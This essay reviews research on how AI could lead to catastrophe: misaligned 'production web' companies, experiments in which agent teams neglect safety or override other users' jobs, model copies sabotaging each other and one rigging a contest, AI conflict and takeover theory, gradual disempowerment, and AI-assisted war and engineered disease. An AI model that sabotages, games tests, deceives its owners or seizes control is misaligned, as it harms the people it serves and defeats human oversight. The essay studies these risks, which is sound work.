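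The story doesn't explain why the companies' owners get so little. A company that served its shareholders well would also automate and grow, but it would spend the proceeds on things they wanted, including breathable air. It could still compete. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their returns, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so its share of the total has fallen by less than a third. Governments also regulate companies to prevent harms much less serious than human extinction.

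Defenders of the production web story reply that owners would give up control gradually. A board might find that meetings with its automated chief executive slow the company down, and tell the system to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none wants to stop alone. This plausibly explains how people might lose oversight, but a system that uses its freedom to do things its owners would hate is misaligned in the ordinary sense. The production web is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how misaligned systems could gain control than as an argument that well-aligned ones are dangerous.

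### How agents behave in groups

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the safety goal, and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety goal and the spending limit.

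In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. More capable models were not consistently better or worse in teams.

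The main problem in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents in a group each leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but for much less in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Giving one agent authority over safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements first worked best.

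*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 12 tasks. In the sepsis and news tasks, all the agents worked towards shared goals. A follow-up study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), instead gave each agent a different user and made the users share something scarce. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could communicate.

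| What the users shared | Measure of success | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

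Some Claude Sonnet 5 agents did nothing, and the proportion that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as the groups sharing the computing budget grew from four users to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models were too aggressive. They cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so training agents only for results could encourage interference.

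Better instructions solved much of the problem in the clinic, raising the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's. Messaging was less useful. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging, although they could still read shared notes.

These experiments are only weak evidence about catastrophe, because the tasks were small and artificial and the failures did not involve agents trying to escape human control. Still, they show that testing an AI alone does not reliably predict how a group of AIs will behave. The remedies may be hard to apply on a larger scale. A company can put one agent in charge of safety, but nobody has that authority over the agents of rival companies and governments. Paliskara and colleagues warn that multi-agent systems that arise on their own may not have a leader.

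### Why capable AIs might fight

AI systems that had escaped human control might have different goals. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, draws on game theory and international relations to examine how such systems could come into conflict.

War is puzzling because it is wasteful. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want resources worth 100. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning them in a war, but each side would lose 20 by fighting. On average, A would gain 60 from fighting and B would gain nothing. Both would do better with any settlement that gave A more than 60 but less than 100.

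One reason rational opponents might still fight is that each knows its own strength better than the other does and can gain by exaggerating it. This could be a serious problem for AIs, whose abilities are hard to measure.

Another is that power can shift. Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 100. They are equally strong today, and each would lose 10 in a war, but next year B will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Fighting now is worth 40 to each of them, so both would prefer a permanent equal split. But next year B could expect to gain 80 by fighting, so it would refuse to leave A with more than 20. If A can't hold B to an equal split, it does better to attack now. In comments on the Effective Altruism Foundation version of the agenda, Clifton stressed that this can happen even when both sides have full information and can divide the prize in any way. Power might shift often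 between AIs that were improving quickly.

Commitments can cause wars as well as prevent them. An AI might gain by committing itself to a demand before its rival does, leaving the rival to accept or fight. If both did this and their demands were incompatible, neither could back down. An AI might also commit itself to carrying out a threat so that others would believe it. If its target had committed never to give in, the threat would be carried out. If the threat was to create suffering, the result could be worse than a war that left nothing behind.

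### Whether they would bargain instead

AIs that could take over the world might be able to avoid these mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes some methods that people do not have. An AI could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood its commitments. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Earlier research showed that agents able to see how each other work can sometimes cooperate where ordinary self-interested players would not. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends this work to cases where each side has private information.

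But AIs might fight before they had developed these methods. During a race for power, revealing how it works could be dangerous for an AI. A rival would need to know that it had received a true copy of the AI's program, and it might be unable to predict what such a complex program would do. Openness would not help much if an AI wanted conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information, but acknowledges that neither is likely to be true in practice. The center is also working on safe Pareto improvements, changes to the way AIs bargain that would leave every side at least as well off, for example by making failed negotiations less destructive.

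Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence about how AIs handle conflict. The company told three copies of the same model to convert one program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With two older models, most runs ended by force or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these, a copy looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers accepted the result.

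This suggests that better AI may be better at making peace. But some of the truces came only after one copy had locked the others out. The copies also had the same training and little at stake. AIs from different developers, competing for control of the world, would have much more to lose by trusting one another.

### What would be left afterwards

The struggle could still end with a single AI in control. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that AIs could merge more easily than human organisations, for example by adopting the same goals. If merged companies were more efficient, some countries might let one AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage over others, and that AI could then turn on humanity. The long-term result would be much the same as if it had been ahead from the start.

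AIs could instead divide the world between them. In a faster version of Critch's story, automated organisations begin trading in a new digital currency and grow powerful within months. Early in the second year, three of them are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. When one begins to pull ahead, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors to avoid conflict, and each fortifies its own. If the agreement lasted, AI could still occupy the whole reachable universe, though it might spend some of its resources on defence.

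People might do slightly better if several AIs divided control than if a single AI ruled, because an AI that cared about people could protect them within its own share. But competition could also make people less safe, because an AI trying not to fall behind might refuse even a short delay to spare them.

A war might prevent expansion by destroying the machines needed to leave Earth, but the destruction would have to be extremely thorough. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for settling other galaxies starts so small that one surviving AI with a working factory might begin again. Even after a very long delay, it would have lost access to only a small fraction of the reachable galaxies.

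War is more likely to end expansion permanently if it happens while AI still depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories. Such a war could kill everyone and leave the AI unable to survive for long. Another species might then eventually evolve to take our place. Once AIs could repair and rebuild their own equipment, a war between them would probably only delay their expansion.

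## Human influence fades without any takeover

In Critch's production web, people lose control because companies stop needing them. People could lose control of governments and culture in the same way, even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of civilisation a little at a time, because companies, governments and individuals would each find it useful to replace human work and judgement with AI.

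People influence institutions openly when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy, but also by being necessary to them. A government that lets its people starve loses its workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even the cruellest regimes of the past relied on people, which limited how badly they could treat everyone and still survive. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this influence because we have never seen a society without it. They argue that today's institutions, whether or not they are just, give people much of what they want and might stop doing so if machines did the work.

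### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour. So people provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Shops serve people because they have money, and most have it because they can do useful work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator could do arithmetic, but someone still had to work out what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. Companies can copy it cheaply and run it all night, and minimum wage laws don't apply to it. People who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

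Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might live well on dividends or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into computing centres running calculations that no human understood or wanted. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be almost free.

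### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues compare the spread of ideas and customs to evolution. A recipe or a farming method spreads because it helps the people who use it. A harmful ideology can spread too, by exploiting human weaknesses, but if it destroys its followers, nobody is left to pass it on. This limit would disappear if AI could create ideas, spread them and act on them without human believers.

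They see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these posts and articles ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

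AI could also test huge numbers of stories, slogans and AI companions to find the ones people can't resist. Societies learned slowly to cope with spam and online propaganda, and they might not have time to adapt to this. Human culture could still flourish even as it lost influence over society. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

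What counts as a loss is harder to define in culture than in the economy, because culture shapes what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) nevertheless treats culture as where disempowerment begins, since people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but its source for this dates from 2014, which is too early to tell us much about today's AI.

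### The state

Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research suggesting that governments' need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged rulers to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators depend on people too, because police officers can refuse orders and armies can stand aside during a revolution.

AI could make governments much less dependent on their citizens. Governments could tax AI companies instead of workers, and replace soldiers and officials with machines. Better surveillance could let them stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws too complicated for voters to follow. A government that refused to automate might fall behind its rivals.

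The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources rather than on its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a tax on AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have little political power but the government shares oil wealth with them. The Gulf states are therefore better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will lose their livelihoods. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's existing institutions may matter a great deal. That supports the paper's advice to pass such taxes while governments still depend on their citizens.

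### Why one institution might not rescue another

Influence between institutions can do harm, even though people might hope to use the state to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly spend their growing wealth on winning over politicians and the public, then grow richer under the favourable rules that result.

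Protecting human influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the government regulates AI-made media to protect culture, it gains more control over what its citizens hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help only if AI had not already distorted their beliefs.

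Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including compulsory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI can own, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect the limits to be mainly stopgaps, because the more wealth is lost to a rule, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries that kept such rules could also lose ground to countries without them. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

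The loss of human influence could become irreversible if people came to rely on AI for food and security and lost the skills to replace it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that a collective system much more powerful than humans could stop them from undoing the changes. He said that nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he seems to have meant AI systems, would not want to go back. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people could keep their formal authority after losing any effective influence.

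These are reasons to expect recovery to be difficult, but they don't show that it would be impossible. A country that kept human experts and some independent means of production would have a much better chance.

### Getting what you measure

The first half of *What failure looks like* gives a different reason for the loss of control. AI learns by trial and error, so it improves fastest at goals that people can measure quickly. For example, people can fairly easily measure whether an advertisement persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to measure whether a conversation helped him work out if he should.

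Christiano expects this gap to widen. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might increase profits by manipulating customers. Investors would still own shares, but if they tried to use their money to change the world, their advisers would only convince them that they had succeeded. People would correct some of these failures at first. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to find the faults, and that AI would also have been trained on measurable goals.

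This fills a gap in Kulveit and colleagues' argument by explaining how people could own an economy without controlling it. But the slow phase might not last long. In the comments on his essay, Christiano guessed that an outright robot takeover might follow within about a year, depending on how early alignment began to fail. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that a halfway state would be unstable, and that people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage or lose almost all control. If so, gradual disempowerment might be a stage on the way to takeover rather than an alternative to it.

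### Slow damage followed by collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as a superintelligent AI turning on its makers would cause the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some further shock causes a sudden collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

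Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they make it fragile, even if it sometimes partly recovers.

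Failures in power grids and financial markets show that damage can spread through connected systems in this way. The accumulative hypothesis also requires that a society could never rebuild, which these failures don't show.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which civilisation can grow richer and more capable while people lose their say in it, whereas Kasirzadeh describes one in which civilisation collapses. If the machines still depended on people when it collapsed, Earth could be left with no civilisation able to reach other stars.

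### Whether human influence is already falling

There is little direct evidence either way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the proportion of company decisions that AI makes, and how much popular entertainment humans create. Each figure needs careful interpretation. For example, a fall in labour's share could mean that machines were gaining control, or only that shareholders were gaining at the expense of workers. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they offer it as shorthand rather than something anyone can measure yet.

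In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend monitoring how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement settles important decisions. They also want organisations to check whether they could put people back in charge. These measures seem more useful than counting how many tasks AI performs, because an organisation can delegate nearly all its work and still be able to take back control.

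*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots, and distinguished it from deferring to an AI. It predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, competition will spread the distortion. Bad conversations could plausibly lead to a loss of control over society in this way, but harm to individual users is not evidence that this loss has begun.

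*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed many human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. But AI has advanced so quickly since 2025 that this assumption is probably not the weakest part of the argument.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

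A critical essay, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI invest their money. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. The critic concludes that the economic argument gives reason to expect extreme inequality between people rather than human disempowerment.

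Even the inequality might be avoidable. The critic suggests that governments could tax AI, use the money to give everyone investments, and let people spend only the returns. People's incomes would then not depend on a new political decision every year.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership does not guarantee power when an economy is changing quickly. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost influence to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost that influence to other people, and today's investors can buy shares in the fastest-growing companies. A better reply is that property needs courts and police to protect it. If the state no longer served people, or gave AI systems the right to own themselves, human owners could lose their property.

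Leaders would also have strong reasons to resist. Only a few dozen people run the most important governments and AI companies, and the critic finds it hard to see how all of them would lose power if they had warnings from truthful AI. Defenders of the argument answer that presidents and chief executives already have less freedom than they seem to. They keep their jobs by doing what helps their country or company compete, and those who put human control first may lose to rivals who don't.

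How much this matters depends on how much human control slows growth. Suppose two groups start out equal. One lets AI run everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 9 per cent. After a century the second group still has about 29 per cent of the total. After a thousand years it would have about 0.01 per cent, but by then the first group would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁴¹, which is impossible on one planet. People could therefore keep some power despite a small disadvantage if growth soon reaches its limits, but a large disadvantage could remove them from power within decades.

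Cheap AI might make institutions work better. Every citizen could have an assistant that read proposed laws and argued for that citizen's interests, and AI could help governments negotiate agreements to slow down. Handing a decision to a wiser, well-aligned AI can give people more of what they want, much as hiring a good lawyer does. The critic thinks not doing so could be a grave mistake.

These benefits depend on companies offering truthful AI and people choosing to use it. Many people might prefer an assistant that flatters them. An AI that faithfully served someone who didn't want bad news might not warn them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that ideologies presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable or inevitable will spread, because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about the danger. If they did, people might not agree that there was a problem, which would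 also weaken the critic's hope that they could deal with gradual problems as they appeared.

Most of the disagreement is about how well-aligned AI will be. The critic guesses that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If AI is badly misaligned, it may take over. Gradual disempowerment is most plausible between these two cases, when AI works well enough that people keep using it but doesn't reliably tell them where things are heading.

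The critic doubts that this middle state would last, because people could have millions of AIs research alignment for years. That would work only if people could tell good alignment research from research that merely looked good. Christiano describes the same difficulty, so the middle state could last longer than the critic expects.

### Expansion that nobody planned

Unless society collapses, gradual disempowerment leaves a working civilisation with better technology than ours. That civilisation could probably build something like Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors and probes. Christiano imagines civilisation spreading through the stars with today's human values "just one of many forces in the world".

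Competition could drive this expansion without anyone planning it. Suppose many companies and states need energy, and one starts building collectors in space. It can then run more factories than the others, which must follow or fall behind. If all but one later decided to stay near the sun, that one could still settle other stars, and the settlements would probably inherit its goals. Over time, most of the settled region would belong to whichever organisations spread fastest, whatever else they valued. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a future in which evolution erodes humanity's potential or core values.

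Competition explains expansion within the solar system better than expansion to other galaxies. A solar collector can soon pay for itself, but a probe sent to another large galaxy would return nothing for millions of years. A civilisation run for short-term profit might never launch one. At least one organisation would have to value distant settlements for their own sake, or want to keep rivals out of them. An agreement that bound every organisation could also prevent expansion, but it would have to hold for a very long time.

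What people kept would depend on how they lost influence. If they still owned part of the economy and their AI agents served them faithfully, they might direct a share of the expansion into space. One per cent of the reachable universe, about 200 million galaxies, would be enormous wealth for the people alive today, but anyone who wanted as many good human lives as possible would consider 99 per cent of the opportunity lost.

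People might instead keep only a comfortable Earth. In the most convincing version the critic could construct, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AI that takes more than 99 per cent of the proceeds for its own purposes. The AI isn't trying to seize power, and people have little selfish reason to resist, because they aren't going to die. Nearly all resources beyond Earth go to goals that no human chose. Whether such a future could still be worth having depends on what the AI does with those resources.

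The worst outcome for people is extinction, as in the production web. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's personal estimate, made in 2024, of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control and then dies out, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s. The critic finds extinction much harder to believe than a loss of influence, because people would have far stronger reasons to anticipate it and cooperate to prevent it.

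Human extinction might make little difference to who settled the rest of the reachable universe. The economy that had displaced people would still occupy Earth, so another intelligent species would have little chance to evolve and build its own civilisation.

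## AI-assisted war or engineered disease, and who could follow on Earth

People could also use AI to start a nuclear war or create a deadly disease. If this happened while machines still depended on human workers, no AI would last long enough to settle other stars. The long-term future would then depend on human survivors or, if there were none, on whatever evolved later.

A disease does not damage machines, so if it killed everyone after robots could maintain themselves, an AI civilisation might carry on without us. Baum and colleagues wrote in 2019 that technology was not yet automated enough to keep an economy running without human upkeep. The risk of an Earth with neither people nor AI is therefore mainly in the years before machines can do this.

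### Nuclear war

A leader who sees signs of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide what to do. Armed forces could use AI to interpret the warnings and recommend a response. This would save time, but a leader might also act on a false alarm because of the AI's recommendation. Better analysis could also expose false alarms, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

AI could also weaken deterrence. Nuclear-armed countries avoid attacking one another partly because each knows the other could retaliate. If AI helped one country find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might fear losing its weapons and fire them first in a crisis. A country might also attack a rival because it expected AI to make that rival unbeatable within a few years.

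Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have described six ways AI could cause a major war, though they think it probably won't cause one.

### Engineered disease

Few people have the skill to make a dangerous virus, but AI could enable more people to do so. It could also help experts design something worse than nature has produced. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, says that AI agents may increasingly plan experiments, operate specialised biological software and direct automated laboratories. This would benefit medicine, but it could also make harmful capabilities easier to obtain and more advanced.

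Scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that there is still time to build several layers of defence before anyone can use AI to make an effective weapon. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence of interest in such help, but they don't show that anyone could have succeeded.

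AI does very well on written tests of biology. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

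Laboratory work is a harder test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with some safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

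Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI may still have helped a little. On a task that involved growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

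The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models often made mistakes in genetic design, and novices may not have been able to spot them. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

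These results make it less likely that a novice could have made a dangerous virus with mid-2025 AI, especially since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They are much weaker evidence about today's stronger models or about laboratories that automate the physical work. We also can't infer from them how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise its mistakes and would need less help to begin with.

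Someone would also need a reason to release a disease that could kill everyone. Most governments and terrorist groups want at least their own supporters to survive. The danger comes from the few that don't, and from weapons that escape or spread further than their makers intended.

### Why killing everyone is so hard

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widespread for AI to kill them all, then looked for scenarios that would disprove it.

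They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI chose targets to produce as much smoke as possible, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. A war on this scale would be an enormous disaster, but some people would probably survive.

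Disease was a more plausible threat. The main obstacle to extinction would be people who isolated themselves once they understood the danger. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. The team thought someone could still make Earth uninhabitable by secretly producing huge amounts of much more powerful greenhouse gases, but this would require industry on a very large scale.

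The last survivors matter because even a disaster that killed 99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million. One that killed 99.99 per cent would leave 820,000, or about 100 in a city of a million, and one that killed 99.99999 per cent would still leave 820. The survivors would disproportionately include people on remote islands, in bunkers and in communities that have no contact with the outside world, so each further reduction would be harder than the one before. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, similarly stresses that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment, to cause extinction.

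Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help it and keep its actions secret. It would also have to keep working after society collapsed, so it could kill the survivors of the initial disaster.

An AI that depended on human workers would not meet the last requirement. Neither would most people who might use AI as a weapon, since the disaster would probably kill them or destroy their organisation. But an AI that could hunt down the last survivors could probably also run an economy without them. The catastrophes most capable of killing everyone are therefore among the most likely to leave an advanced civilisation on Earth.

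The study's conclusion about nuclear war depends on the current number of warheads, and countries could build more. Several disasters might also happen together, such as a pandemic during a famine that followed a war. An earlier study of such chains of disasters found that it is hard to reach extinction without one decisive event. Baum and colleagues find this convincing, but warn that nobody can be sure what an unprecedented catastrophe would do.

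### Whether survivors could rebuild

Survivors would first need to have enough children. Estimates of the smallest human population that could last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000. Baum and colleagues note that groups of perhaps only 70 people may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia. But survivors count towards a viable population only if they can reach one another, so a thousand people in a hundred separate bunkers might have worse prospects than 300 in one valley.

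Where survivors lived would also matter. A small group on a continent could spread out and grow, while a group on a remote island might last for centuries and then die out in a storm, an epidemic or a civil war.

Survivors would have important advantages over the first farmers. They could find instructions in libraries, and they would have crops and livestock improved by thousands of years of breeding. The ruins of cities would contain metal that had already been refined. A pandemic would leave most buildings and machines intact, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many. Subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, now among the world's poorest people, might be the best prepared for life afterwards.

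Survivors would also have plenty of time. People went from the first farms to spacecraft in roughly 10,000 years. If survivors took a hundred times as long, the delay would put only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies we could reach today beyond their reach.

The first argument against recovery is that farming could be harder for survivors. Modern agriculture has damaged some soils and is using up the most accessible deposits of phosphorus, an essential fertiliser. Soils would gradually improve, but survivors might forget how to farm or lose the best crops in the meantime.

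The climate could be another obstacle. Over the past million years, long cold periods have alternated with warm ones lasting roughly 15,000 years each. People with minds like ours have probably lived in three warm periods, but they developed agriculture only in the present one, which has had an unusually stable climate. Baum and colleagues tentatively infer that only about a third of warm periods are suitable for agriculture. Greenhouse gases could extend the present one by 30,000 to 500,000 years, giving survivors more time, but a hotter world could also bring deserts and disease.

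Industry might be harder to rebuild than agriculture because we have already burned much of the coal and oil that people could reach with simple tools. Survivors could use charcoal and water power, but these would probably make industrial growth slower and more expensive.

They would also have to do more than recover once. A rebuilt civilisation would eventually develop dangerous weapons again, and it could collapse again before it settled other planets. Suppose that a civilisation at our level has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to other stars, a 40 per cent chance of collapsing and rebuilding, and a 10 per cent chance of failing for good. If every rebuilt civilisation faces the same odds, the chance that one of them eventually succeeds is

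0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%

This is true however many times civilisation has already collapsed, so one more collapse does no lasting damage. Suppose instead that each collapse uses up resources and halves the next civilisation's chance of success, while the chance of rebuilding stays at 40 per cent. Our chance of eventual success is then 62.5 per cent, but it drops to about 31 per cent after one collapse. A disaster that people survived would therefore destroy half the expected value of the future, even if they rebuilt everything we have now.

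The numbers are invented, but they show why optimists and pessimists about recovery can reach such different conclusions. If hundreds of thousands of people survived on several continents, I think no single obstacle on this list would be likely to stop them from rebuilding, but it is much less certain that their descendants would reach the stars.

### Another intelligent species

If nobody survived, evolution might eventually produce another species that rebuilt civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), puts the chance of this above 50 per cent if the disaster spared most other mammals. He treats settlement by aliens as a separate possibility.

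Complex life has a lot of time left on Earth. The sun is slowly getting brighter, which will eventually make Earth too hot for complex life or leave too little carbon dioxide for plants. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues expect this to happen in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion.

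Humans evolved about 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out. If that wait were typical, another intelligent species would almost certainly evolve in the next billion years. But we can't assume it was typical, because anyone who wonders how likely intelligence is must live on a planet where it evolved, however unlikely that was.

### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter developed this thought into a theory in 1983. He noticed that humans took roughly half the sun's lifetime to appear, although evolution and the burning of stars are very different processes. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if the two processes usually took about the same time. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets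 never produce it, and the few exceptions are those where it happened to evolve in time.

He suggested that the delay comes from a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions that each take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". The origin of life and the emergence of the first complex cells might be two of these steps.

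Suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years, and each hard step takes 50 billion years on average. The chance that a single step happens in time is 1 − e^(−5/50), or 9.5 per cent. The steps have to happen in order, so the chance of completing them all falls quickly as the number of steps rises.

| Number of hard steps | Chance that all of them happen in time | Average time left on planets that succeed |
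|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.5 billion years |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.7 billion years |
| 4 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 billion years |

The last column assumes that on the rare planets where every step happens, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, so *n* steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 roughly equal parts. Harder steps would make success rarer but hardly change the spacing. Earth seems to have about one billion of its five billion habitable years left, which fits four hard steps. Carter originally proposed only one or two because he thought Earth would stay habitable for much longer. Later estimates include four, five and six, and the evidence is consistent with as many as twelve.

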